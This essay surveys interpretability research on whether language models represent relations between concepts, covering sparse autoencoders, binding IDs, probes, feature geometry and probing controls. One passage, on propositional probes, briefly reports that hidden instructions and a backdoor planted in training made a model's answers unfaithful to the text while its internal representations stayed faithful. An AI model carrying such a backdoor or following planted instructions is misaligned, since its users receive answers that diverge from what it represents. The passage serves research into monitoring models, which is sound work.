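Finding a feature for each concept can be misleading evidence of what a model knows. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from any text. They used an automatic scoring method in which a language model labels features and the labels are tested on how well they predict where the features are active. The features scored about as interpretable as those from trained models. A likely reason is that even a random network produces different patterns for "dog" and "car", and an SAE can pick up that difference.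 Beckmann and Queloz cite this study, among others, for the limitations of SAEs.

A transformer with random weights is a real counterpart to network B. Researchers might find readable features in it for both "dog" and "animal", yet it hasn't learned that dogs are animals. A readable label is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything, and even weaker evidence that it has learned how two concepts relate. This doesn't mean that the features of trained models are artefacts, and steering gives independent evidence for some of them.

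In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. With a dictionary of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. The model may still use something like a feature that appears in only one dictionary, because there can be several useful ways to divide up the same activations. But a claim about how the model connects its "dog" feature to its "animal" feature may depend on which dictionary the researchers trained. Testing whether an intervention changes the model's behaviour is a better guide to whether the model uses that division.

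### Who lives where

Even if every feature were the model's own, a list of the active ones wouldn't show whether Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand, or the other way around. Connecting each person to the right country is called the binding problem.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this question mainly in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They told the model, for example, that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to take Bob's country from the prompt and the capital of Thailand from its weights.

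They proposed that the model adds a marker, which they call a binding ID, to the activations for each name and country:

Alice: f(Alice) + b₁   France: f(France) + c₁

Bob: f(Bob) + b₂   Thailand: f(Thailand) + c₂

Here f gives the part that identifies the person or country, b₁ and b₂ are the IDs for names, and c₁ and c₂ are the matching IDs for countries. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches his.

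If this is right, swapping the countries' IDs should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. The researchers estimated the difference between c₁ and c₂ by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. Accuracy, measured against the original prompt, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. The scoring compared only the two candidate answers, so the model was almost always giving the other person's city. Swapping the names' IDs had the same effect. Swapping both restored the original matches and brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depended on the vectors' particular directions.

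This is much better evidence about a relation than a pair of features. It shows that the model uses something to distinguish Alice's country from Bob's, and that changing it changes the answer as predicted. But it doesn't show that the ID means "lives in". Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs in three-person prompts with IDs from an unrelated task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was still 71%, compared with 88% for IDs from the original task and about 33% by chance. An ID that can connect a shape to its colour as well as a person to a country records only that two things belong together. If Alice lives in France but was born in Peru, the model needs something else to distinguish where she lives from where she was born.

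The mechanism has other limits too. It appeared only in sufficiently large models, the prompts were artificial, and a question-answering task turned up a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes several ways in which a model might retrieve the right country:

- A positional mechanism finds it by the order of the pairs, so a question about Bob leads to the second pair.
- A lexical mechanism finds the pair that contains the name "Bob".
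- A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which works only if that answer appears in the prompt.

All of these give the same answer on an ordinary prompt. The positional one is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the activations to other positions makes little difference, because an ID could record the original order and move with the activations.

Bindings also have to change when the facts do, for example if Bob moves to France. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, found a small circuit of attention heads that passes on updated bindings and uses them when the model is asked a question. The circuit supports the same behaviour in Gemma and Llama models, but the two families carry the binding information differently within the attention heads. *Do Language Models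 Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-70B reads a text about objects being moved between boxes, it doesn't encode the contents of all the boxes at the last token. The model may not need a complete record there if it can look up a box when asked about it. Researchers who examined only the last token could therefore miss relations that the model can still answer questions about.

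### Reading whole facts from activations

Binding can also help an outside observer recover facts from a model. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) built the probes that Chalmers describes, which find names and countries and match them. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the probes are meant to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

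Feng and colleagues trained these probes on simple, templated texts, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Hidden instructions, a backdoor planted in training and gender bias each made the model's answers unfaithful to the text, but the facts the probes recovered were still faithful to it. Feng and colleagues interpret this to mean that models often represent a text correctly and then fail to use that representation in their answers. So a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model doesn't represent the relation.

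These probes cover a fixed set of relations and properties, which makes it easier to work out the relation. If "nurse" can only be an occupation and the probes link Greg to "nurse", the relation must be "works as". A link between Alice and "France" could mean either that she lives there or that she was born there. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a more detailed structure, with a separate cell for each combination of an entity and a relation. In a comparison on a gender-bias task, its method recovered bindings more reliably than the earlier one. This structure is closer to what knowing a relation requires, because it records how two things are related as well as that they are related.

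### How a model could combine features

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a model could represent how concepts relate. It starts from the usual assumption that a model adds its features together. Addition ignores order, so a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck would get the same representation.

A matrix can fix this. Let the dog feature be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the animal feature (0, 1, 0, 0). Their sum is (1, 1, 0, 0) in either order. Now let M be a matrix that moves the first two numbers to the last two places, and represent a subject x and an object y as:

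r = x + My

"A dog is an animal" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and "an animal is a dog" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The two claims now have different representations, and a later layer can read the subject from the first two places and the object from the last two.

An SAE trained on many such representations would probably find two directions for "dog", one for dogs as subjects and one for dogs as objects. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. A researcher who labelled both "dog" would lose the difference that matters most for the relation. To understand the features, the researcher would need to find M, which is not in the SAE's dictionary.

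Other schemes would be harder to detect. A model could have a separate direction for every ordered pair of concepts, but a thousand concepts make a million pairs, and many pairs would occur too rarely for an SAE to find their directions. Binding IDs could be hard to detect because their values might follow no consistent pattern from one text to the next, as long as different IDs within a text stay far enough apart. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that standard methods miss "dark matter". They present these consequences as conjectures based on idealised cases, and experiments on language models support only some of the schemes.

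### Would a complete list of features be enough?

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that building larger dictionaries until they include everything might not work. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that models represent many things as directions, but doubts the stronger claim that they represent nearly everything this way. Work on SAEs often also assumes that people can understand each direction on its own. If both claims were true, researchers could use a large enough dictionary to learn everything the model computes, including how it relates concepts.

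Smith worries that a larger dictionary may just list combinations. Suppose a model represents 200 countries and three relations separately, and combines them as needed. A dictionary with 203 entries would describe it well. A larger one might have 600 entries, such as "capital of France" and "currency of Japan", and hide that the model uses the same relation for every country. Smith also points out that some internal quantities matter only because of their role in a computation, so examples of input text won't explain them. Binding IDs are probably an example of such quantities.

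His other main objection, which draws on Dennett, is that a system can know something without having a separate state that represents it. Dennett calls this tacit representation, and it is broader than Davies's tacit knowledge, which requires a common cause behind all the relevant answers. Network A, for example, has no feature for "is a kind of" or for the fact that dogs are animals, but it gives the right answer because of one weight. A search through its features would miss this, so failing to find a feature for a relation is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

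### Is a feature already a kind of connection?

Beckmann and Queloz give features more credit. They start from a view common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing or property under a single feature.
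- State-of-the-world understanding connects features to represent facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that the model implements as a circuit.

On this view, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is already an achievement because it brings together photographs, names and descriptions that have almost nothing in common on the surface, and it affects what the model writes. Beckmann and Queloz argue that training gives a feature its role by selecting whatever helps the model predict text. They think this can also give the feature a function that it may perform well or badly, which some philosophers require of a real representation. They treat this as only one tier of understanding, and they have evidence for the others. For example, when researchers changed the internal representation of the board in a small model trained on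 Othello moves, the model chose moves that were legal only on the changed board. Another network learned a general method for adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and the method also worked for sums the network had never seen.

A feature in the conceptual tier that is active for both "the Golden Gate" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco" connects two descriptions of the same bridge. The link between dogs and animals is different because it relates two different things.

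Some descriptions do involve another relation, though. If a France feature is active for "the country whose capital is Paris", the model may have used the fact about Paris to identify the country. If an animal feature is active for dogs, whales and rare lizards but not for kennels or leads, the model is grouping different kinds of animal together and separating them from things that merely appear in the same texts. That would be evidence about the relation "is a kind of", provided that the model also used the grouping in its answers. This approach works less well for capitals, because a France feature that is active for "Paris" might also be active for "Lyon" and "baguette", which would show only that the model associates all of them with France.

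Beckmann and Queloz count the link from "cat" to "mammal" as part of conceptual understanding because, like inferentialists, they think it is part of what the concept means. But in their explanation, the model makes this link through a feed-forward layer that activates the mammal feature in response to the cat feature. In their simplified account of a fact, one strong weight similarly connects a Golden Gate Bridge neuron to an "in San Francisco" neuron. Networks A and B differ in this kind of weight. So even if the link is part of the concept, finding both features does not show that the model links them. Researchers also need evidence about the layer that connects the features, and Beckmann and Queloz cite intervention studies that provide some for factual recall.

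A right answer may also come from several mechanisms at once. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of many sports, while his name raises the score of "basketball" and lowers those of the alternatives. Something similar could happen with capitals. Suppose that "capital" adds 2 to the scores of Paris, Rome and Tokyo, and "France" adds 2 to those of Paris and Lyon. Paris gets the highest score, 4, although neither contribution alone represents Paris as the capital of France. Such a model would answer most questions about capitals correctly, but it could go wrong if it strongly associated a country with another country's capital.

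Researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the form of arguments about kinds, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so some A are C", but other mechanisms that respond to the content can overwhelm it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations". Beckmann and Queloz see this as a reason to trust such a model less than a person who relies on a few general principles, even if part of the model follows the rule.

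## Does an arrangement of features that mirrors a relation show knowledge of it?

Even if a model has separate features for "dog" and "animal", the positions of those features might record how the two concepts are related. A map records relations in this way. Readers can see that Oslo is north of Rome from the positions of the two dots, without a written statement. Placing each city once fixes the distance and direction between every pair. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence, meaning a match between relations among internal states and relations among the things they stand for.

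Researchers have found arrangements of features in language models that appear to mirror relations among kinds of animal, places and days of the week. A model with such an arrangement could know many instances of a relation without storing each one. But some of these patterns also appear in models that have learned nothing, and others have little effect on a model's answers.

### Nested categories

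Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where each token's score is the product of that token's vector and the final activation. They treated a category as a set of tokens, so "mammal" includes "dog", "cats", "Tiger" and so on. One category is subordinate to another if all its tokens also belong to the other.

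An "animal" direction, on their definition, must make animal tokens likelier without making mammals likelier relative to birds. A direction that favoured mammals would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". They proved that every animal token must then give the same reading along the animal direction, so that "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog" is, and that every other token must give zero. As a result, the step from "animal" to "mammal" has to be perpendicular to the animal vector. Three numbers are enough for an example:

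animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0), bird = (1, 0, 1)

The first number in each vector marks something as an animal, and the other two distinguish the kinds of animal. Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" gives (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal" because their dot product is 0. Subtracting "bird" from "mammal" gives (0, 1, −1), which is also perpendicular to "animal".

Park and colleagues measured these angles after whitening the space (rescaling it so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction). They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that organises English words by kind, and reported that the geometry in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models matched WordNet's hierarchy. Sets of categories such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish formed polytopes (flat-sided shapes) with one category at each corner.

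### Made-up categories with the same geometry

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same code produced the same right angles and polytopes for five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects. Joy and sadness also came out roughly perpendicular, although opposites might be expected to point in opposite directions. The patterns appeared even when random, untrained vectors replaced the model's token vectors.

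A small example explains why. Suppose that a vocabulary has six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* on its own a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then:

blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

blegg · (lant − blegg) = ⅓ − ⅓ = 0

The original example adds the token vectors, which doesn't give exactly zero, but averaging them fits Park and colleagues' definition better. The result doesn't depend on which tokens are bleggs. For any parent category with *p* tokens, and any smaller category inside it, both products equal 1/*p* and cancel out, so any set of tokens inside a larger set passes the test, even if the grouping is meaningless.

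Real vocabularies contain more tokens than a vector has numbers, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. But the cosine of the angle between two random vectors of n numbers is typically within about 1/√n of 0, its value for a right angle. For the Gemma model with 2,048 numbers per token, 1/√n is about 0.02, so even random vectors have approximately this geometry. Random vectors form the polytopes just as easily, because in so many dimensions a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

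A defence of the original result, published with *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, adds a control that shuffles the words. In its example, a child category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent those words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained, so having words in common is enough to produce them. Testing whether meaning contributes anything requires estimating the parent's and child's vectors from separate sets of words, as the defence then does. If "mammal", estimated from one set, still fits "animal", estimated from another, the overlap can't be the reason. Shuffled categories would also have to fail this test before the fit could be attributed to meaning.

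Even a hierarchy that passed would describe only the model's output vocabulary. Further experiments would have to show that the model uses the hierarchy to infer, for example, that a whippet is an animal.

### Hierarchies among SAE features

SAE features could also form a hierarchy based on which ones are active together. If the model represents dogs as animals, an animal feature should be active whenever a dog feature is. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for a good hierarchy and tested six kinds of SAE against them. They trained the SAEs only on image representations from three models (CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B), so the results may not carry over to text.

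They first require that people can understand each feature on its own. Their other requirements are easiest to explain with a parent feature for tennis and a child feature for tennis rackets:

- **Hierarchical abstractness:** the racket feature should be more specific than the tennis feature, which they measured by how similar the images that activate each feature are to one another.
- **Sibling similarity:** the children of "tennis", such as "racket" and "serve", should resemble one another.
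- **Activation implication:** the tennis feature should be active whenever the racket feature is. The score is the probability that the parent is active, given that the child is.
- **Activation dominance:** when both are active, the tennis feature should usually be at least as strong.
- **Frequent refinement:** when the tennis feature is active, at least one of its children often should be too.
- **Conditional correlation:** the tennis feature and its strongest active child should rise and fall together.

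Activation implication shows the direction of the relation. Suppose a dog feature is active for 200 images and an animal feature is active for 190 of them. The score is 190/200 = 0.95. In the other direction it might be only 0.1, because most pictures of animals don't show dogs. But if leads rarely appear without dogs, a feature for dog leads could also score 0.95 with "dog" as its parent, even though a lead is not a kind of dog. Grandien and colleagues deliberately allow such cases. For example, a racket is an aspect of tennis, not a kind of tennis. So even a perfect score would not show which relation links the two features.

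Most of the SAEs don't come with a hierarchy, so the team built one by linking two features if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, with cases weighted by the child's strength. This nearly guarantees a high score for activation implication, so the other scores are more informative. On CLIP, the hierarchy built from a standard SAE covered about a third of the SAE's 6,144 features. Children were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But parents often had no active child, and the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent.

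Most hierarchies had few features below the second level, but one variant, trained to reconstruct images at several levels of sparsity at once, had over 1,100 at the third level or deeper. Another variant had a two-level hierarchy built into its design. Its parents and children were reliably active together, but many of the children had no clear meaning and were less specific than their parents. Designing features to be active together therefore doesn't guarantee a meaningful hierarchy.

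Some of the groups the SAEs found reflected a shared appearance or word rather than a shared kind. One group included angels with birds, probably because both have wings. Another combined swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". CLIP learned from captioned images, and these things share a word.

### Feature absorption

An SAE can also hide a relation that the model represents. Suppose a model represents animals with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for whatever is distinctive about dogs, so a text about a dog has the activation (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild this with an animal feature and a dog feature, each with a value of 1, for a total of 2. Or it could learn one dog feature that points along (0.71, 0.71) and give it a value of 1.41. Both options rebuild the activation equally well, but the sparsity penalty grows with the total, so training favours the single feature.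 The animal feature then stays at 0 for dogs, although it is still active for horses and cats.

In feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024, a sparse autoencoder moves the information that a dog is an animal into its dog feature, so its animal feature doesn't activate on dogs. The dog feature's direction still overlaps with the animal direction, but someone who looked only at which features were active might conclude that the model doesn't treat dogs as animals.

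Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form, in which the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. A more prominent racket, for example, might weaken the tennis feature even though it is stronger evidence of tennis. They saw many groups with this pattern in every kind of SAE for which they could build a hierarchy. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent hierarchies might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

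Some SAEs may also be limited in how well they can separate a category from the rest of its parent category. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat each concept as a set of examples. In a common type of SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so features that are all active for every dog are also all active for anything that lies between dogs in the activation space. If some wolves lie there, no such group of features can pick out all the dogs without including those wolves. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also note that a hierarchy derived from a model's activations need not match the human one.

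### Maps of places

Distances and directions between places are a more demanding pattern to match than the nesting of categories. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for this pattern in Llama-2, a model family now several generations old. They ran 39,585 place names from around the world through the models, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations.

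On the world map, the probe for the largest model predicted the locations of places it wasn't trained on with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The score was 0.86 for places in the United States and only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. More flexible, non-linear probes scored only slightly higher on the world map, at 0.93.

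Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a model could produce this result without having a map. Suppose it has a separate feature for each country, which is active for places in that country. A probe could multiply the France feature by France's latitude, the Japan feature by Japan's latitude, and so on, then add up the results. It would put every place near the centre of its country, even though the model had stored only which country each place is in. The geography would come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

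To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and checked how well the probe located places in that country. The error for each place was the share of places in the dataset whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. They called this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinate system, because features for larger regions could also explain it. For example, a feature for being in South America would help the probe locate Peru.

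A map could also reflect how people write about places. Earlier studies recovered rough coordinates for a few hundred well-known cities from how often their names occur together in text. If texts tend to mention nearby cities together, a model could learn much the same pattern whether or not it can tell which of two cities is further north.

### Circles for days of the week

Some relations need a shape that closes on itself. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends are far apart, although Monday follows Sunday. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. On an ideal circle, day number k is at:

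(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Rotating the circle by 360°/7, or about 51°, takes each day to the next, including Sunday to Monday. A circle of twelve months would work the same way with steps of 30°. If later layers did this rotation, one mechanism would cover all seven instances of "is the day before", which would meet Davies's main condition for tacit knowledge. But a model could have the circle and still look up each day's successor separately.

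Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found the circle in Llama 3.1 8B, along with curved shapes for colours, ages and temperatures. They call these smooth shapes manifolds. When they gradually moved the activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the position on the circle affects what the model writes. To test the relation itself, researchers could make the same move and ask the model which day comes next. If the model uses the circle to work out the answer, the answer should change from Thursday to Friday.

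An SAE can describe such a circle in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small group of features describes the whole circle and the same group is active for every day. In tiling, each feature covers one stretch, so one might cover Wednesday and another the weekend. On artificial data with known shapes, they found that capture was best when the SAE could use about four features at a time. On real models, they found a fragmented mixture of capture and tiling that they call dilution, in which many overlapping features each cover part of the shape.

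A researcher who inspected these features one by one could label a Wednesday feature correctly without noticing the circle. Different SAEs could also divide the same circle in different ways, which may partly explain the differences Paulo and Belrose found between training runs. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some shapes by looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or exclude one another. They warn that comparing the features' directions may not be enough.

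### Newman's objection

An older argument gives reason to doubt that a matching structure shows much. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that all we know of the physical world, beyond what we perceive, is its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any collection of things can have any structure if it has enough members.

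Any three objects, including three internal states of a model, can be made to mirror the north-to-south order of Oslo, Berlin and Rome. We can pair each state with a city and call one state "above" another if its city is north of the other's. The states then match the cities perfectly, but only because we defined "above" to make them match.

The usual reply is to count only relations that exist independently of the pairing, such as distance in the activation space. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested, without training a probe, whether countries that are close together on Earth are also close together in the activations of two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. The average rank correlation for GPT-Neo was about 0.2. This means that if we compare two countries' distances from a third, their order in the activations matches their order on Earth about 60% of the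 time, where chance is 50%. The match is far weaker than those found with probes, partly because activations reflect many things besides location.

A probe's thousands of adjustable weights bring back some of the freedom that Newman objected to. Testing the probe on places it wasn't trained on limits that freedom, and leaving whole countries out of the training data limits it further. But choosing a relation in advance isn't always enough to show knowledge. The right angles that Park and colleagues report don't depend on how anyone pairs vectors with categories, but almost any nested categories have them. Causal explanations of a model's behaviour have a similar problem, since more than one mapping can fit the same interventions.

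Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) adds that relations among internal states represent something only if later processing is sensitive to those relations and their correspondence to relations in the world helps explain how the system succeeds at its tasks. One of his examples is the place cells in a rat's brain, which are active when the rat is in particular locations. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another, and the rat appears to use these links to plan routes. If nothing in the rat's brain responded to the links, they would not represent the layout of its surroundings, even though they matched it.

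Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argue that success in using a representation should depend on how closely its structure matches what it represents. A hiker with a distorted map, for example, gets lost in ways that depend on the distortion. This suggests testing a language model by distorting its internal map and seeing whether its answers go wrong in the way one would predict from the distortion.

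### Changing the internal map

Gurnee and Tegmark tried a simple version of this with time. They found a neuron in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model that tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing the neuron at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a work was written. This is evidence that the model uses the neuron for dates, but they did not test whether the model uses its map to work out how places are related.

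Chen and colleagues gave GPT-Neo prompts that named a city and continued "is located in the country of". At the twelfth layer, they adjusted the city's activation in small steps so that a probe's estimate of the city's location moved towards or away from the true one. Eighty steps towards the true location raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while eighty steps away from it lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to almost zero.

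The researchers suggest that the model was already using its spatial information about as well as it could, so improving that information had little effect. But the large drop may have occurred because pushing an activation further and further from the true location took it outside the range that later layers can handle. This could ruin the answer even if the model never used the map. In a related experiment, random changes had no effect on accuracy, which counts against the idea that any disturbance does harm. That experiment used a separate classifier, which the researchers had trained to name the country from the model's last layer.

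They also used the classifier to test a specific distortion. When they moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, while those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. A distorted map would produce this pattern, and general damage wouldn't easily explain it. But the scores changed too little to alter the classifier's answer. Features for countries or continents could also produce the pattern, because moving towards Buenos Aires would strengthen a South America feature. A question such as "Is Tokyo north of Sydney?" would be a better test, since the answer depends on how the two places are related.

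Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied relations stated in the prompt, such as "The cup is above the table". They estimated a direction for each of six spatial relations in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. In a good spatial model, "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions, and both should be perpendicular to "left". Adding the directions for "above" and "right" should give the direction for "diagonally above and to the right".

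Projecting the directions onto the three dimensions in which they varied most made this structure very clear. In that space, the sum of the directions for two relations was almost parallel to the direction for the combined relation, with an average cosine of 0.99 for the four diagonals in a flat plane. In the model's full activation space, the average was only 0.40. A match that depends so much on the choice of dimensions needs independent evidence that the model uses those dimensions.

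To get that evidence, they added each relation's direction to the activations just before the model answered, then asked where the object was. They counted a trial as a success if the answer named that relation. The table compares the success rates, each from 100 trials, with a score for how nearly opposite the directions were in layer 24. A score of 1 means exactly opposite.

| Pair of relations | Opposition in the full space | Opposition after projection | Steering success |
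|---|---|---|---|
| above / below | 0.45 | 0.98 | 100% / 100% |
| left / right | 0.96 | 1.00 | 100% / 79% |
| in front / behind | 0.11 | 1.00 | 62% / 5% |

The overall success rate was 74.3%, which Tehenan and colleagues take as evidence that the model uses these dimensions. But the geometry did not reliably predict which relations they could steer. After projection, "in front" and "behind" were more nearly opposite than "above" and "below", yet steering towards "behind" almost always failed. The researchers suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but that doesn't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word.

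A simpler explanation, even for the perfect scores, is that adding the direction for "above" may just make the model more likely to write that word, without changing how it represents the cup's position. Researchers could check this by adding the same direction and then asking where the table is in relation to the cup. The model should answer "below" if the intervention changed the represented positions, but might answer "above" again if it only made that word more likely.

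## What does it show when a probe can read a relation from a model's activations?

A probe usually reads a property of one thing, such as the latitude of a city. To look for a relation, researchers can give a probe two activations, for example those for "Oslo" and "Rome", and train it to predict whether the first city is north of the second. If it gets new pairs right, the relation is decodable. But the probe may be computing the relation itself by comparing the two cities' latitudes, instead of reading it from the model.

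### Where does the comparison happen?

Oslo is at about 60 degrees north and Rome at about 42. Suppose that one direction, w, in a model's activations gives each city's latitude, roughly as the probes for maps of places suggest. A linear probe could use w for the first city and −w for the second:

score = w · h(Oslo) − w · h(Rome) = 60 − 42 = 18

Here h is the activation for each city, and a positive score means "north of". Swapping the cities gives a score of −18. This probe would be right about almost any two cities, and its answers would be transitive. But the probe does the subtraction, so a model that stored every city's latitude and never compared two of them would give the same result. The probe's success therefore shows that the model represents latitudes, but not that it represents "north of".

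The same problem arises when a probe reads a single activation, such as the one at the end of "Is Oslo north of Rome?" That activation might contain both latitudes, as (60, 42), and a probe with weights (1, −1) would again do the subtraction itself.

There is some evidence that models make comparisons of this kind. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained one probe to estimate each number from its own activation, then compared the two estimates. For numbers within about 15% of each other, comparing the estimates did no better than chance. They trained another probe on the activation at the question's last token to predict directly which number was larger. For four of the seven models,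 this probe did much better than the first method on close pairs. They infer that these models compare the numbers internally. That seems likely, although the activation at the last token might instead hold more precise copies of both numbers.

### Learning the words instead of the relation

A probe for "is a kind of" can succeed without comparing the two words. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, raised this problem for classifiers trained on pairs of word vectors, the usual way to represent words before today's language models. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) explains that if the training pairs include (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), a classifier may learn only that "animal" is often the right second word, and then accept any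 pair that ends in it. *HyperLex* (2016), which presents word pairs that people rated for how far one is a type of the other, reports a real case in which two regression models trained on those pairs gave (plant, animal) a high score.

Some simple algebra shows why linear probes are prone to this. A linear probe that reads two separate vectors gives a score to the first word and a score to the second, and adds them. So whatever weights it learns:

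s(dog, animal) + s(oak, plant) = s(dog, plant) + s(oak, animal)

Suppose the probe accepts a pair when its score is above zero. If it accepts both true pairs on the left, the total is positive, so at least one of the false pairs on the right must also score above zero. So no linear probe can classify all four pairs correctly from separate word vectors. A linear probe can compute "north of" by subtracting one place's latitude from the other's, but "is a kind of" depends on the particular combination of words.

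If a linear probe gets all four right on a transformer's activations, something must have combined the words before the probe read them, which the transformer's attention blocks can do. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the words itself, so its success wouldn't show whether the relation came from the transformer or the probe.

### Controls for a probe

Several controls help to rule out explanations like these, and each deals with a different one.

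Researchers can test whether a probe has memorised words by holding out concepts. In a lexical split, the training and test pairs share no words, so a probe can't rely on having learned that "animal" is often the correct answer. *Improving Hypernymy Detection* argues that practical systems more often have to classify new pairs of familiar words, which makes this split stricter than many uses require. But it is the better test of whether a probe has found a relation, especially when it includes false pairs such as (oak, animal).

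A flexible probe might also be able to learn almost any labels. To test for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 giving each word a random label and training the same probe to predict it. They defined selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the random one. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used this control on probes that seemed to recover the colours of objects. The right colour was among their top ten answers more than 82% of the time, but only because some colours are common answers, and the control led Nadaf to reject six such results.

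Even a selective probe may be reading something the model didn't learn in training. To check, researchers train the same kind of probe on a model with the same architecture but random weights, like the models Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on. The difference between the two probes' scores estimates how much training contributed.

For an input-only baseline, researchers train an ordinary classifier on the input text, or on numbers taken from it, without using the language model. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model has computed anything beyond what is easy to get from the input.

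None of these controls tests whether the model uses what the probe reads. In amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced, researchers remove the decoded information from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. One way to do this is mean projection. Suppose the average activation is μ₁ for true pairs and μ₀ for false ones, and d is a direction of length 1 pointing from μ₀ to μ₁. The researcher changes each activation x to:

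x′ = x − (x · d)d

Afterwards, both groups have the same average, so a linear probe has no overall difference left to use. But a more complicated pattern could survive, so if the model performs as well as before, it may be using the information in another form.

Removal can also damage information it wasn't meant to remove. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three removal methods. With INLP, an older method that removes many directions one after another, removing random directions did more harm than removing the target information in two cases out of three. That didn't happen with mean projection or with LEACE, a related method. Models also recovered better after these two methods when given the removed information back, which suggests that they had lost less other information.

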